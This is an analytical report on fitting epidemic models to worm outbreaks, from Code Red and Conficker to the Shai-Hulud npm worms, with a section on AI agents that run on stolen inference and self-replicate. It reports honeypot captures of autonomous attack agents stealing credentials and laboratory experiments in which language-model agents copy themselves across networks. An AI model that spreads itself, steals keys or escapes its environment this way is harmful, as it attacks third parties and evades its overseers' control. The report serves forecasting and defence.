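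In *A Time-dependent SIS-model for Long-term Computer Worm Evolution* (2016), Märtens, Asghari and colleagues fitted a version of the SIS model to this record after the fact. They counted the addresses that contacted the sinkhole each hour, averaged the counts by week and discarded the most extreme tenth of the data points, since the sinkhole had sometimes been offline. Their model kept the transmission rate constant, because the worm's code hardly changed, and let the removal rate vary over time.

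With five adjustable parameters, the model accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the worldwide counts. But the ordinary SIR model, with four parameters and a constant removal rate, fit equally well. Because the two models make opposite assumptions about reinfection, the worldwide curve can't be used to tell whether reinfection mattered, although other reports had documented that it happened.

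The estimated rates are no more reliable than the choice of model. In the five-parameter version, each infected machine causes one new infection every 23 weeks if all other machines are susceptible. Adding a sixth parameter hardly changes the curve but lengthens this to 38 weeks, and the 95 per cent confidence ranges of the two estimates do not overlap. The published coefficients of the five-parameter version also make the removal rate negative for roughly the first eight months, which would literally mean that cleaning machines created infections. The flexible removal rate is probably compensating for something that the constant transmission rate leaves out.

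Märtens and colleagues write that several combinations of parameter values often produce similar trends, which makes it nearly impossible to draw conclusions about security practice with confidence. They think that adding parameters would make this problem worse and that researchers need a way to measure the hidden rates directly.

The time-varying model's flexibility did help with smaller populations, where the data are less smooth. It fitted better than SIR, or about as well, in 37 of 40 countries. It could follow infections that levelled off or rose again, whereas the SIR curve can only fall after its peak. Of the 30 individual networks with the most infected addresses, four had records so irregular that no model fitted them.

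A patch for the flaw that Conficker exploited was available before the sinkhole record began, so patching alone does not explain the long decline. Märtens and colleagues suggest that much of it may have come from owners replacing old machines. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten had earlier analyzed the same data without an epidemic model. They described each country's infection curve by a few features, such as its decline, and compared these with factors like software piracy and the market shares of operating systems. This let them look for causes of slow cleaning, which cannot be identified from a removal rate fitted to infection counts.

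### Botnets that shrink at night

In *Modeling Botnet Propagation Using Time Zones* (2006), Dagon, Zou and Lee tested whether a model fitted to one outbreak could predict the next. With help from domain name system operators, they redirected about 50 botnets to a sinkhole over six months. The largest had 350,000 machines. Activity in each region rose and fell every day, apparently because people switched their computers off at night.

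Dagon and colleagues added this rhythm to the SIR model. Let α(t) be the fraction of machines in a time zone that are switched on at time t. With Z for removed machines, as before, the equation for a single zone is

dI/dt = βα(t)²I(N − I − Z) − γα(t)I

The infection term contains α twice because both the attacking machine and its target must be on. The removal term contains it once, on the assumption that owners clean machines only while the machines are on. If half the machines are off, new infections fall to a quarter of their rate with all machines on and removals fall to half, so the reproduction number is halved.

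The daily cycle of machines turning on and off can determine whether a worm spreads at all. If all machines are on for 12 hours and half are on for the other 12, the fraction online, α, has a mean of 0.75, and α² has a mean of 0.625. This cycle multiplies the reproduction number by the ratio 0.625/0.75, or about 0.83. A worm with an R0 of 1.1 among machines that are always on would have an R0 of about 0.92 under this cycle and would die out. Dagon and colleagues model a worm that crosses time zones with one such equation per group of zones, adding up the infections arriving from every group.

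The model was first compared with the 350,000-machine botnet in Europe, where it followed the daily waves much better than plain SIR did. This comparison is a weak test because α(t), which gives the model its daily rhythm, was derived from the same botnet's traffic.

In their second test, Dagon and colleagues used three botnets that had appeared within three weeks of each other and exploited the same vulnerability. They fitted the model to one botnet and used it to predict the daily course of the other two. The predictions were good for Europe but worse for North America, where one botnet grew slightly after the first two days although the model predicted it would shrink. In Asia, the first two days followed a different pattern from the third. The researchers suspect that regions spanning many time zones are harder to treat as one group.

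The researchers scaled all the botnets to a comparable size before comparing them, so they tested only the timing and shape of the waves. They note that the model does not predict how many machines a botnet will infect. They also expected its accuracy to decline as people cleaned or replaced their machines, but their data covered too short a period to measure how quickly.

The daily rhythm can also mislead defenders who use early growth to decide which of two outbreaks is more urgent. Dagon and colleagues simulated two identical worms like Code Red, one released at 00:00 UTC and the other at 06:00. The midnight worm spread faster in its first hours, but about eight hours after release the 06:00 worm had overtaken it, because more machines were coming online.

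### Forecasting an outbreak from its first hours

Without an earlier botnet to work from, a forecaster has to use the first infections of the outbreak itself. Staniford came close to doing this with Code Red. He posted the first version of the SI fit, which he described as "late night, hasty math", to a security mailing list about eight hours after the July outbreak stopped and before the worm returned on 1 August (Staniford 2001, *Code-Red*).

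At 17:00 UTC on 1 August 2001, Staniford estimated that Code Red's transmission rate was 0.75 per hour and inferred that the number of vulnerable servers was about 45 per cent of July's (*Re: CodeRed Activity*, 2001). He made this estimate quickly, during the outbreak, but too late for it to serve as a forecast. New infections had already peaked between 14:00 and 16:00, according to counts that Moore and colleagues later published. Eight hours after the first estimate, Staniford lowered the rate to 0.7 and reported that the worm had nearly run out of new targets (*CRv2 August 1st dynamics*, 2001).

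Zou and colleagues designed a system that would give such an estimate much earlier. Monitors on unused addresses would report probes to a central server, which would regularly update its estimate of the worm's growth rate. The system would raise the alarm when this estimate settled at a positive value. Random bursts of traffic can set off an alarm based on a simple traffic threshold, but they should not set off this one because they do not grow exponentially.

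A method for detecting worms from their estimated growth rate was tested on simulated outbreaks, with monitors covering about one in 4,000 internet addresses. For a worm like Code Red, the growth rate became steady enough to reveal the worm between 199 and 223 minutes, as infections rose from 1 to 2 per cent of vulnerable machines, though the estimate was still rough. With each infected machine initially infecting 1.8 others per hour, defenders would then have had a little over two hours before the worm held half the vulnerable machines. The method detected a simulated Slammer worm after 45 seconds, when it had infected about 1 per cent of vulnerable machines and was less than a minute from infecting half.

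The simulated worms followed the same SI equation that the estimator uses, so the test shows that a monitor can recover the growth rate from noisy data if a worm fits the model. It doesn't show how often real worms fit it. Zou and colleagues expect their equation to fail for some worms, such as those that spread along existing connections between machines or exploit several vulnerabilities.

The number of monitored addresses also matters. A monitor detects an infected machine only when that machine probes it, so the raw count lags the true one. In simulations, a correction for this lag worked with 131,000 monitored addresses but gave a very noisy count with 16,000. The method has no equivalent for infections that never contact an unused address.

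### How fast must containment be?

Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, used the models to study how quickly and how widely defenders would have to act to contain an outbreak, rather than to predict a particular one. They simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and 10 probes per second from each infected one. They counted an outbreak as contained if the worm had infected no more than 1 per cent of vulnerable machines after 24 hours, which they took as the least time specialists would need to develop and distribute a cure.

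Chance plays a large part in the early hours, so each simulation was run at least 100 times and the design was based on a bad case, the 95th percentile. After four hours without any defence, the worm had infected 55 per cent of the machines on average, but the 95th percentile was 80 per cent. A forecast from the average curve can be wrong by this much even when every rate is exactly right.

The first defence tested was a blacklist. Some time after each infection, all other machines learn the infected machine's address and ignore its traffic. The second was a content filter, which recognises the worm itself, so one detection is enough to block every copy. When every machine on the internet took part, the blacklist contained the worm if the reaction time was under 20 minutes, and the filter contained it if the reaction time was under two hours.

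A reaction time of 20 minutes corresponds to the epidemic threshold, R0 = 1. At 10 probes per second, an infected machine finds a new victim every 20 minutes on average, so if the blacklist blocks it sooner, it infects fewer than one other. With a reaction time of 30 minutes, R0 is 1.5, and by the formula for infections of equal length the worm would reach about 58 per cent of vulnerable machines. The paper is therefore too pessimistic in stating that the worm would eventually infect all of them with any reaction time longer than 20 minutes.

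The threshold also depends on which estimate of Code Red's speed is right. With the rate Staniford and colleagues fitted to the real outbreak, defenders would have had 33 minutes instead of 20. The table gives the same calculation for the other fitted outbreaks. Its last column is the longest average infection time that keeps R0 at or below 1.

| Outbreak | Transmission rate | Longest average infection |
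|---|---|---|
| Slammer, 2003 (from its doubling time) | 4.9 per minute | 12 seconds |
| Code Red, July 2001 | 1.8 per hour | 33 minutes |
| Code Red, August 2001 | 0.7 per hour | 86 minutes |
| Conficker, 2009–2014 (two fits) | 0.043 or 0.026 per week | 23 or 38 weeks |

How quickly infected machines must be cleaned depends on how fast the worm spreads. Cleaning a machine within a day would be far too late to contain Slammer, but more than a hundred times faster than necessary for Conficker.

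Moore and colleagues also varied the speed of the worm. At 100 probes per second, defenders could hold infections to 10 per cent if a blacklist reacted within 3 minutes or a filter within 18. At 1,000 probes per second, even a filter had to react within 2 minutes. Elsewhere the paper gives 18 minutes as the deadline for a 1 per cent limit, but 10 per cent is more plausible. A filter had to react within two hours to hold the slower worm to 1 per cent, and a worm ten times as fast would leave a tenth of that time, or about 12 minutes.

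Universal participation is unrealistic, so the researchers repeated the simulations with the filter on a map of the internet's networks, placing 338,652 of Code Red's victims in the networks where they had been. With a reaction time of two hours, the worm reached more than a quarter of the machines even when three-quarters of customer networks filtered it at their borders. Filtering by large internet providers was much more effective because they carry traffic between other networks. When the 40 best-connected providers filtered the worm, it infected less than 5 per cent of the machines.

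Filters at the 100 best-connected providers could not contain the worm that sent 100 probes per second, however quickly they reacted. These providers covered about 99 per cent of the paths between vulnerable machines, yet the worm still infected at least 18 per cent of the machines within a day. On an open network, an infected machine probing at that rate finds about 30 victims an hour. With 1 per cent of the paths open, it still finds one roughly every three hours, and the simulation never cleans infected machines. Defenders would therefore have to close the remaining paths or clean the infected machines.

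## What has been seen of agents running on stolen inference?

Security companies have caught attack agents using other people's inference, and they have seen agents break into real organisations. But by early December 2026 no report had turned up of an agent that stole the credentials for its own inference and spread outside a laboratory. Researchers therefore don't yet have infection records to fit a model to, as they did for Code Red and Conficker.

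To close the loop, an agent has to run on inference that somebody else pays for, attack a real target, capture a key or server that gives access to more inference, and then run on what it captured. The public cases mostly document the use of stolen inference, because security companies can set traps for that step.

### What a decoy records

Most of the evidence comes from honeypots, which are decoy servers that look like unprotected AI services and record whatever strangers send them. Zenity Labs, the research arm of the security company Zenity, explains that model servers generally keep no memory between calls, so the attacker's software sends the agent's complete instructions, conversation and tool definitions with every request. Honeypots therefore capture an agent's plan in unusual detail, but they cannot show the attack itself, which happens elsewhere, if it happens at all.

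Decoys also attract a great deal of traffic that has nothing to do with agents. The most recent count is in Lenhard (2026), *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, published on 5 December. Lenhard's company, Vectoral, put 14 decoys online in late October, and in four weeks they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. About three-quarters of the requests only checked which models were available or whether the server was working. Only 630 addresses, about 6 per cent, tried to use a model. More than twice as many (1,362) searched for passwords, keys and configuration files. About 30 addresses tried to override a model's safety rules, and Lenhard describes one of them as clearly aiming at cyber abuse. He reports no agent that spread by itself.

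Treating the 11,312 addresses as a count of infections would overstate even ordinary misuse about eighteenfold. Code Red's probes were much easier to interpret, because almost every sender was an infected machine. A request to a decoy may come from an agent, a reseller, a curious person or another researcher, and none of these is necessarily a victim.

### A tool still under development

The attack tool that Sysdig caught in June 2026 clearly used stolen inference. Clark reports four sessions on an exposed model server between 12 and 14 June, lasting about 15 hours in all. The tool's most frequent kind of request, sent well over a hundred times, was for the model to find credentials, including API keys, in captured files. But the tool was only rehearsing how to gain new access, using practice targets, and Sysdig saw no real victim.

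The developer kept changing the tool while Sysdig watched, adding stages during the first day and taking some existing ones through several versions. All the additions were in place when the tool returned two days later. A forecaster would have the same difficulty here as with Code Red, whose corrected version could not have been predicted from the harmless one released a week earlier. Clark notes that the developer's intentions are unclear and that the tool might have a legitimate use, although taking the computing power was illegal either way.

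The tool asked the server for at least seven models by name, including three commercial ones that this kind of server doesn't offer. Clark infers that the developer had built it to work with any supplier and had pointed it at a free one. Revoking a key won't necessarily end an infection by such a tool, because its operator can switch to an exposed server. Clark cites independent researchers who counted roughly 175,000 exposed servers running one popular program, in more than 130 countries. An exposed server also has no spending limit and sends no invoice, so its owner may notice only that the machine is busy.

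A month earlier, Sysdig had documented an intrusion in which it could see the attack but not the model behind it. An agent broke into an organisation and reached an internal database in four steps. The attacker may have stolen the inference or paid for it. It is also unclear whether stolen inference was used in an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. Guan and colleagues recount that an agent carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the attack operations, and people stepped in at only four to six decision points per campaign. Both cases show that agents can attack real organisations with little human help.

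### Agents that reached only a decoy

Zenity Labs caught three operators trying to run attack agents on its decoys. It dates the activity to March through May 2026, though the events it dates individually all fall on 19 and 20 March. One operator aimed an autonomous agent at a real company's website, but the decoy blocked the attempt. Repeated commands to try again suggest that a person was steering the agent. A second operator connected a large set of attack tools to a decoy but gave the agent no target. The third gave a coding agent instructions for analysing websites and then sent only test messages.

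None of the three captured anything. They do suggest that the practice isn't limited to one inventive developer, since Zenity Labs considers them separate operators and at least two used publicly available attack frameworks instead of writing their own. An operator using such a framework needs to find an exposed server and change a setting.

The agent that Symantec captured in the summer of 2026 covers more of the loop than any other case, at least in its design. Poireault reports that its operators built it to find exposed model servers, break into other systems, steal credentials and reinfect compromised machines, taking up to 100,000 actions without human approval. Its targets included gateways to companies' paid accounts, according to *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026). If the reinfection worked, the SIS model would suit this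 agent better than SIR, because the agent would soon return to machines that owners had cleaned without fixing the weakness.

All of this comes from the agent's instructions, since the decoy did not execute its tools. Even if the agent found model servers, it might not be able to move its own inference to one of them without help.

The operators also wanted to make money by mining cryptocurrency. They instructed the agent to install miners, and a day later the decoy received a separate mining script, which it recorded but did not run. A captured machine that mines cryptocurrency earns money for the operators but does not directly help the agent's next attack. The income could pay for inference, but only if a person spends it on that.

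Symantec's decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Markovic reports that most were surveys of model servers, attempts to use stolen keys and searches for configuration files. The total therefore measures general interest in exposed AI services. It can't be used to estimate how many copies of this agent existed, or to tell whether there was more than one.

### Keys that buyers bring themselves

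The clearest case of an agent built to run on stolen keys, rather than on exposed servers, is an autonomous attack tool advertised for sale. The security company Bitsight found the seller while following 16 underground forums from February to August 2026, according to *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026). Buyers enter stolen keys, set a spending limit and supply a list of targets, and the keys' owners pay for the inference.

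The tool's buyers have to obtain keys somewhere else, so the number of attacks depends on how many keys thieves steal and sell, and a successful attack does not automatically supply the keys for the next. Bitsight expects criminals to start selling stolen keys specifically to run such tools. That would create a loop in which keys stolen in one attack could be sold to run others. The loop could still grow, but its speed would depend on prices, trust between criminals and the number of buyers, none of which appears in an epidemic model.

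The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines. Bitsight cannot verify these results, which come from the seller's own dashboard. A "finding" in a security scan is also normally only a possible weakness, and many findings never lead to a break-in. The advertisement is good evidence that someone wants to sell attacks that run on stolen keys, but it does not show how many such attacks have succeeded.

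Bitsight's forum data also suggest why a self-financing loop might remain rare. According to Pogorelec, skilled forum members are turning to open-weight models, which they can run on rented servers where no provider checks requests or bans accounts. Resellers offer access to models far below the official price. An attacker with cheap, dependable inference has less reason to build an agent that must steal its own. But rent payments leave a trail, and the attacker loses the servers when the money runs out. Bitsight also counted what people discussed, not what they did, so its data can't show which method attackers use most.

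### Which steps are missing?

The table shows how much of the loop each field case documents. "Planned" means a step appears in the agent's instructions but nobody saw the agent carry it out.

| Case | Ran on stolen inference | Attacked a real target | Captured new access | Ran on captured access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May intrusion (Clark) | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| June attack tool (Clark) | Yes | No | On practice targets at most | No |
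| Operator with a target (Zenity Labs) | Tried on a decoy | Tried, blocked | No | No |
| Two other operators (Zenity Labs) | Tested on a decoy | No | No | No |
| Tool for sale (Pogorelec) | Advertised | Claimed by seller | No, buyers bring keys | No |
| Agent with 100,000 steps (Poireault) | Tried on a decoy | Planned | Planned | Not seen |

No case has a "yes" in the last column, and only the May intrusion has a "yes" for a real target. News coverage from November and early December 2026 reported no closed loop in the wild either. Worms that spread through software packages have reused stolen credentials to reach new victims, but they needed the credentials for access, not to pay for a model.

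No complete loop has been documented, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because the available methods would probably miss one. A decoy that gave an agent useful answers and let it proceed might help it attack other people, so researchers have good reason to stop the agent early. To document a complete loop, somebody would have to match a key that an agent stole from one victim with the account that paid for a later attack on another. The first victim may see only an unexpected bill, and the second sees an intrusion but can't tell where the model ran. A provider could connect the two if both keys belonged to its customers.

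The evidence a forecaster most needs is missing, because no one has observed an agent running on access it had captured. There are therefore no field data for estimating how many new infections each infection causes, or the time between infections. The closest substitutes come from laboratories.

### A worm in a laboratory network

In 2026, Guan and colleagues built a worm designed to run an open-weight model on captured machines, so it needed no keys. In its 15 week-long runs, it placed working copies on an average of 20.4 of the 33 hosts. The longest chain of infections in each run averaged 5.1 generations, and in two runs it reached seven.

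In these 15 runs, however, the model ran on a shared pool of processors rather than on the captured machines. The researchers used the pool because they had 30 graphics processors and wanted to run several copies of the network at once. When the worm captured one of the five machines designated as having a graphics processor, it installed a copy of the agent but did not have to set up the model. The main experiment therefore measured how the worm spreads when its supply of inference is guaranteed.

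Guan and colleagues tested the missing step separately, on machines with processors physically attached. The worm installed the model service and launched a working copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8 per cent). With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51 to 82 per cent. They acknowledge that the main experiment may have overstated how fast a worm starting with a single processor would spread, because that processor could become a bottleneck. They argue that the shared pool did not inflate the number of hosts reached, since a copy that fails to set up its own model can fall back on an earlier one. That argument depends on the earlier models staying available, and no defender in this experiment was trying to shut them down.

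In Palisade Research's self-replication experiment, AI agents had already run on captured hardware and spread from it, but the chain passed through only three targets. According to Euronews (2026), the researchers stressed that they had used intentionally vulnerable systems and that real networks often have monitoring and stronger protection.

The network in Guan and colleagues' experiment was also unusually easy to infect. The researchers planted weaknesses, left out defences and let every host reach every other. They gave the worm special tools for installing itself after finding that the agent often failed to do this without them. With these tools, it placed a working copy on 88 per cent of the hosts it had fully taken over.

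Individual attacks were much less reliable. The worm correctly identified a host's weakness in 82 per cent of attempts but gained full control in only 44 per cent. When it failed, the most common reason was that it had chosen a suitable attack but written faulty code. The worm made up for this because other copies could retry a difficult host after one failed, and a week without defenders allowed many attempts. In a monitored network, each failed attempt would also be a chance for somebody to notice the worm.

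Patching might offer less protection against such a worm than it did against Code Red. On three more hosts, the researchers planted flaws that had become public only after the model's training ended. When given published information about these flaws, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. In an epidemic model, the susceptible population would include every machine with a weakness the agent can exploit, and it would grow whenever someone published a new one.

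### What the growth curve can tell a forecaster

Past worms spread exponentially at first, but Guan and colleagues' worm grew roughly along a straight line and then slowed, taking about five days to reach half the network. The simplest epidemic model, called SI, would have predicted too few victims early on and too many later if it had been fitted to start from one machine and reach half the network on day five. It gives about four victims after two and a half days, while steady growth gives about eight. After seven days it gives about 26, while the real worm averaged 20.4.

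Guan and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the network's limited size and the difficulty of the remaining hosts. The initial straight-line growth could have several causes. A network of 33 hosts leaves room for only about five doublings, and the worm probably infected the easiest hosts first. The shared processors may also have mattered. If they were already busy, another copy of the worm would have added no attacks, because all the copies shared the same inference. A loop that runs on stolen keys could face the same constraint. Its speed would then depend on how much inference its keys allow, and a hundred copies on one key would spread no faster than a few.

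The worm's copies also cooperated in ways that the standard equations leave out. They reserved targets so that two copies would not attack the same host, and they shared the passwords they found. Any copy could therefore use a password found on one machine to get into another. This cooperation violates the branching-process assumption that each infection causes new ones independently of the rest.

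The experiment could not have located the epidemic threshold, because there is no threshold unless infected machines are removed, and nobody cleaned any. Calculating a reproduction number from the results doesn't help. In an average run, 21.4 machines, counting the attacker's own, caused 20.4 new infections, or 0.95 each. This figure would be below one for any outbreak that starts from a single machine, because every infection except the first has exactly one source.

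The experiment gives a better indication of the generation interval. If the longest chain has 5.1 generations after seven days, its steps averaged at most about 1.4 days. Long chains tend to consist of quick steps, so the typical interval may be longer. The worm needed hundreds of model calls for each target, which made it far slower than Code Red or Slammer. Guan and colleagues point out that this gives defenders more time, but expect the advantage to shrink as models and processors get faster.

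They deliberately left out stolen keys, to show that a worm could spread even if providers' controls were perfect. They write that a future worm could use API keys and cloud computing as well as the hardware it captures. Defenders would then have to cut off both sources, because copies could still run on captured processors after the keys were revoked, and the keys might last long enough for the worm to capture new machines after defenders cleaned the old ones.

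### Newer experiments with smaller models

*Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes an experiment that two Anthropic researchers reported in October 2026. They had a large open-weight model try to install a smaller one on eight machines in an isolated network. It reached all eight in four out of five runs and seven in the other. The installed model had 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and did not lead the attacks, so the number of installed copies doesn't show that the captured machines could have kept the attack going by themselves.

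The study also found that infections can become more effective from one generation to the next. When each generation passed the next its notes on solving installation problems, the success rate for installing the model rose from 45 per cent to as much as 84 per cent. The epidemic models fitted to Code Red and Conficker assume that later infections spread no better than earlier ones, which was reasonable for worms whose code hardly changed. For an agent that keeps notes, a transmission rate estimated from the first few generations could be too low by almost half.

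Anthropic's researchers expect models with fewer than 30 billion parameters to manage the whole process of self-replication as early as the end of 2026. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Small AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate on IoT Devices, Anthropic Warns* that such models might spread across poorly secured household devices. To find out whether those devices could run a useful model, the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 cheap television boxes. They set it up themselves, so the experiment tested the hardware but not self-replication.

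The 15 boxes together produced 0.39 tokens per second, or about 34,000 a day. 华尔街见闻 reports the researchers' estimate that a botnet of two million such devices could run 133,000 copies of the model and produce 80,000 tokens per second, about as much as 40 high-end graphics processors. At the measured speed, it would produce about 52,000 tokens per second. An agent on these devices would need no provider and no key, but each copy would take about five months to generate 5 million tokens, the amount METR's test model could use productively on a single task.

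## What do worms that spread by stolen credentials show?

The real outbreaks closest to a self-financing loop are those of Shai-Hulud, a family of worms that has used stolen credentials to spread through software packages since September 2025. The credentials do not pay for a model, but each infection depends on a secret that its owner or a central provider can revoke.

### How a publishing token carries a worm

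A package registry is an online library of software components, called packages, which developers' computers download and install, often automatically. The largest is npm, which GitHub runs for the JavaScript programming language. A publishing token lets a program release new versions of a package without a person present, so a worm that steals the token can add itself to other packages the token covers.

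Anyone who installs an infected version may run the worm, and some of their machines hold tokens for more packages. When people publish by hand, npm can require a second proof of identity (two-factor authentication). Haynes (2025) explains in *Understanding NPM Worms and the Shai-Hulud Attack* that tokens let software publish without this step and often stay valid for a long time.

The infection alternates between packages and machines, much as malaria alternates between mosquitoes and people. Defenders can break the cycle by taking down infected packages, so they can't reach more machines, or by revoking stolen tokens, so the worm can't use them to publish.

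### September 2025

Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, dated the first infected package to about 17:58 UTC on 14 September (Krebs on Security, 2025). The worm used each stolen token to infect the 20 most popular packages it could reach. GitHub learned of the outbreak the same day (GitHub, *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*, 2025). By 16 September, researchers had counted at least 187 infected packages, and Eriksen had seen no new ones for about six hours.

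A week later, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, put the total at over 500 in *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025). Some of the increase may be older infections that were discovered late. GitHub removed more than 500 packages and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the worm. It credits its own action and that of package maintainers with preventing "an endless stream of attacks". The upload block could stop an infected machine from passing on the worm even while the stolen token still worked, but only if GitHub recognised the code.

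### November 2025

The second wave started on 24 November with packages from AsyncAPI, an open-source project. According to the project's timeline in Padhy's *Shai-Hulud*, the worm published its first infected versions at 03:58 UTC, and Eriksen alerted the project at 10:02. AsyncAPI began revoking its npm tokens at 10:42, and npm removed the packages at 11:46.

Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) combined lists from seven security companies and counted 796 infected packages in 1,092 versions. The last one Datadog saw appeared at 18:00 UTC, 14 hours after the first. Datadog inferred from this that npm may have blocked further infections, so the reason the wave ended is partly a guess.

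One step in the worm's spread is documented at both the source and the target. According to Chehab's *Root Cause Analysis*, an automated process at the software company Postman installed infected AsyncAPI packages at 05:00 UTC. The process had access to a token for 17 packages that lacked two-factor protection. Within 15 minutes, the worm had published three infected versions of each.

Postman noticed the infection at 08:04 and revoked the token at 08:31, more than three hours after the worm had last used it. By 10:11, Postman had removed 13 of the 17 packages. Other developers' public packages depended on the remaining four, and npm's rules don't let an owner remove such packages. npm removed them at 15:56, almost 11 hours after the infection, although Chehab's summary gives the figure as six. The rule kept the best-connected packages available longest, though defenders following network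 models would remove those first.

The link also gives an uncertain estimate of the generation interval. The worm took about an hour to get from AsyncAPI to Postman, according to AsyncAPI's timeline. Chehab dates the compromise of AsyncAPI four hours earlier, which would make the interval about five hours.

### The variants of 2026

By October 2026, *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) described such outbreaks as ordinary. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* reports that one wave began on 11 May, when attackers hijacked legitimate release processes to publish infected packages. In an attack from the same campaign, one stolen token was enough to publish 639 infected versions of 323 packages in 22 minutes, according to Akeyless, a company that sells credential management.

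On 19 May, npm invalidated every token that could publish without two-factor authentication, according to VPNCentral's *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack*. The security training organisation SANS cites a figure of about 61,274 tokens. Some automated publishing stopped working until maintainers replaced their tokens.

The August wave has the most detailed timeline. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) dates the first infected package to 09:35 UTC on 4 August. An automated monitor flagged the surge within minutes, a public alarm followed at 10:17, and npm began removing packages at 10:39. By 13:20, the worm had infected at least 444 packages across 2,212 versions. As of Likhith's last update, at 18:10, the count was still rising and the latest available version of two packages was still infected.

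More than 400 of the 444 packages became infected after the public alarm, and about half after npm had started removing packages. Removing a package does not revoke the tokens the worm has already stolen from machines that installed it.

The next outbreaks were much smaller. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that Aikido found an already documented version of the worm in four package releases in early September, its first appearance in 111 days. Its previous appearance was therefore around 20 May, just after the mass revocation, which fits the view that revocation ended the May outbreak. Cross (2026) reports in *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* that a variant infected a release of one package on 8 October before the registry withdrew it.

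The table compares the three waves with the best records. Times run from the first infected package.

| Wave | Infected packages | Discovery | First dated removals | End of spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2025 | Over 500 | Same day | No exact time published | Slowing by 16 September |
| 24 November 2025 | 796 | 4 hours (Postman), 6 hours (AsyncAPI) | By 6 hours | Last new package seen after 14 hours |
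| 4 August 2026 | At least 444 | 43 minutes (public alarm) | 64 minutes | Still spreading after 8½ hours |

Discovery was much faster in August than in November, but the worm was spreading so quickly that an hour's delay still let it infect hundreds of packages.

### What the responses did to the removal rate

An infected package stays infectious until somebody takes it down, so faster takedowns raise the removal rate. GitHub scans every new version on npm, but a person confirms each detection before the package comes down. GitHub says developers publish over 30,000 packages a day, so wrongly blocking even 1 per cent would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases. The removal rate therefore depends partly on how many false alarms the registry and its users will accept.

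Detecting stolen credentials took far longer than revoking them in three cases from the November wave. In the third case, the worm infected an engineer's machine at the software company Trigger.dev.

| Victim | Infection to detection | Detection to revocation |
|---|---|---|
| AsyncAPI | 6 hours 3 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Postman | 3 hours 5 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Trigger.dev | About 19 hours | 4 minutes |

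If all three companies had revoked their credentials as soon as they learned of the problem, the infections would have been only slightly shorter. An earlier warning would have helped them much more, though three companies that published their timelines may not be typical.

Even an early warning helps only if it comes before the worm's next step. Postman's token was useful to the worm for 15 minutes, after which the infected packages could spread without the token. Revoking it an hour after infection would have prevented further releases but not the 17 infections that had already happened. In SIR terms, an infection transmits most at the start, so shortening its later part does little to lower R.

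GitHub also withdrew tokens before any thief had used them. On 9 December 2025 it permanently revoked all of npm's older "classic" tokens (GitHub, *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available*, 2025). No large wave was under way, so this mainly reduced the number of susceptible accounts, as vaccination would. It also ended any hidden infections where attackers were saving a stolen classic token for later.

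The withdrawal came two weeks after the November wave began. GitHub's *npm security update* (2025) had set the deadline at 19 November, five days before the wave. Meeting that deadline would have left the worm fewer tokens to steal, but it is unclear how much difference this would have made. For example, AsyncAPI's stolen token was three years old, but Padhy doesn't say whether it was a classic token.

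A shorter lifetime makes a stolen token expire sooner, even if nobody notices the theft. GitHub first planned to limit the remaining tokens to seven days. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) instead made seven days the default for new tokens with publishing rights and set a maximum of 90 days, where there had been no maximum before. GitHub shortened lifetimes to reduce the damage from stolen tokens. This works against a thief who waits, but a worm that needs 15 minutes can use a seven-day token almost as well as a three-year one. The two-hour login sessions that GitHub introduced in December offer more protection, mainly because publishing during a session also requires two-factor authentication.

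A susceptible population can grow back quickly after a mass revocation. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* found that the August worm could spread only with tokens that publish without two-factor authentication. npm had revoked all tokens of that type 11 weeks earlier, in May 2026, but maintainers had evidently created enough new ones for the worm to reach hundreds of packages. This is closer to the SIS model than to SIR, since accounts became susceptible again as soon as their owners replaced the revoked tokens. According to Akeyless, such tokens will be able to publish directly until January 2027.

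Revoking a stolen token also fails to end an infection if the thief has already used it to create another token. Until the end of July 2026, a thief with one of these tokens could create new ones or add a maintainer to a package. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) describes the change that made both actions require a person. The change took effect four days before the August wave and did not stop the worm from publishing, but it should make revoking a token more likely to end an infection.

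Other measures lower the transmission rate instead. GitHub lists several from 2026, including an option to hold each new release until a person approves it and a version of npm that no longer runs packages' installation scripts by default. Since July, GitHub's tool for proposing software updates has waited until a release is three days old, except for security fixes. The previous November, npm had removed the AsyncAPI and Postman packages within 12 hours, so a three-day wait would have avoided them. The delay makes slow takedowns less dangerous because fewer machines install a package before its removal. But it covers only updates that come through the tool, and the August wave spread anyway.

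### Did revocation end the waves?

Semgrep's *Why Do Worms Work* (2026) acknowledges that each wave ends because owners revoke their tokens and the registry removes the infected packages, leaving the worm no way to continue. The dates partly support this account, since new infections fell sharply within two days in September 2025 and apparently stopped within a day in November. But takedowns, upload blocks and revocations happened almost together, so the records do not show how much revocation contributed by itself.

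Semgrep objects that the damage outlasts the spread, because the worm has already sent stolen secrets to its operators by the time the registry is clean. The worm hit an engineer at Trigger.dev more than two hours after Datadog saw the last infected package appear. The attackers used the stolen access for 17 hours, and the company noticed only after they had begun to destroy its data. Its own packages remained safe, so a count of infected packages would miss this infection.

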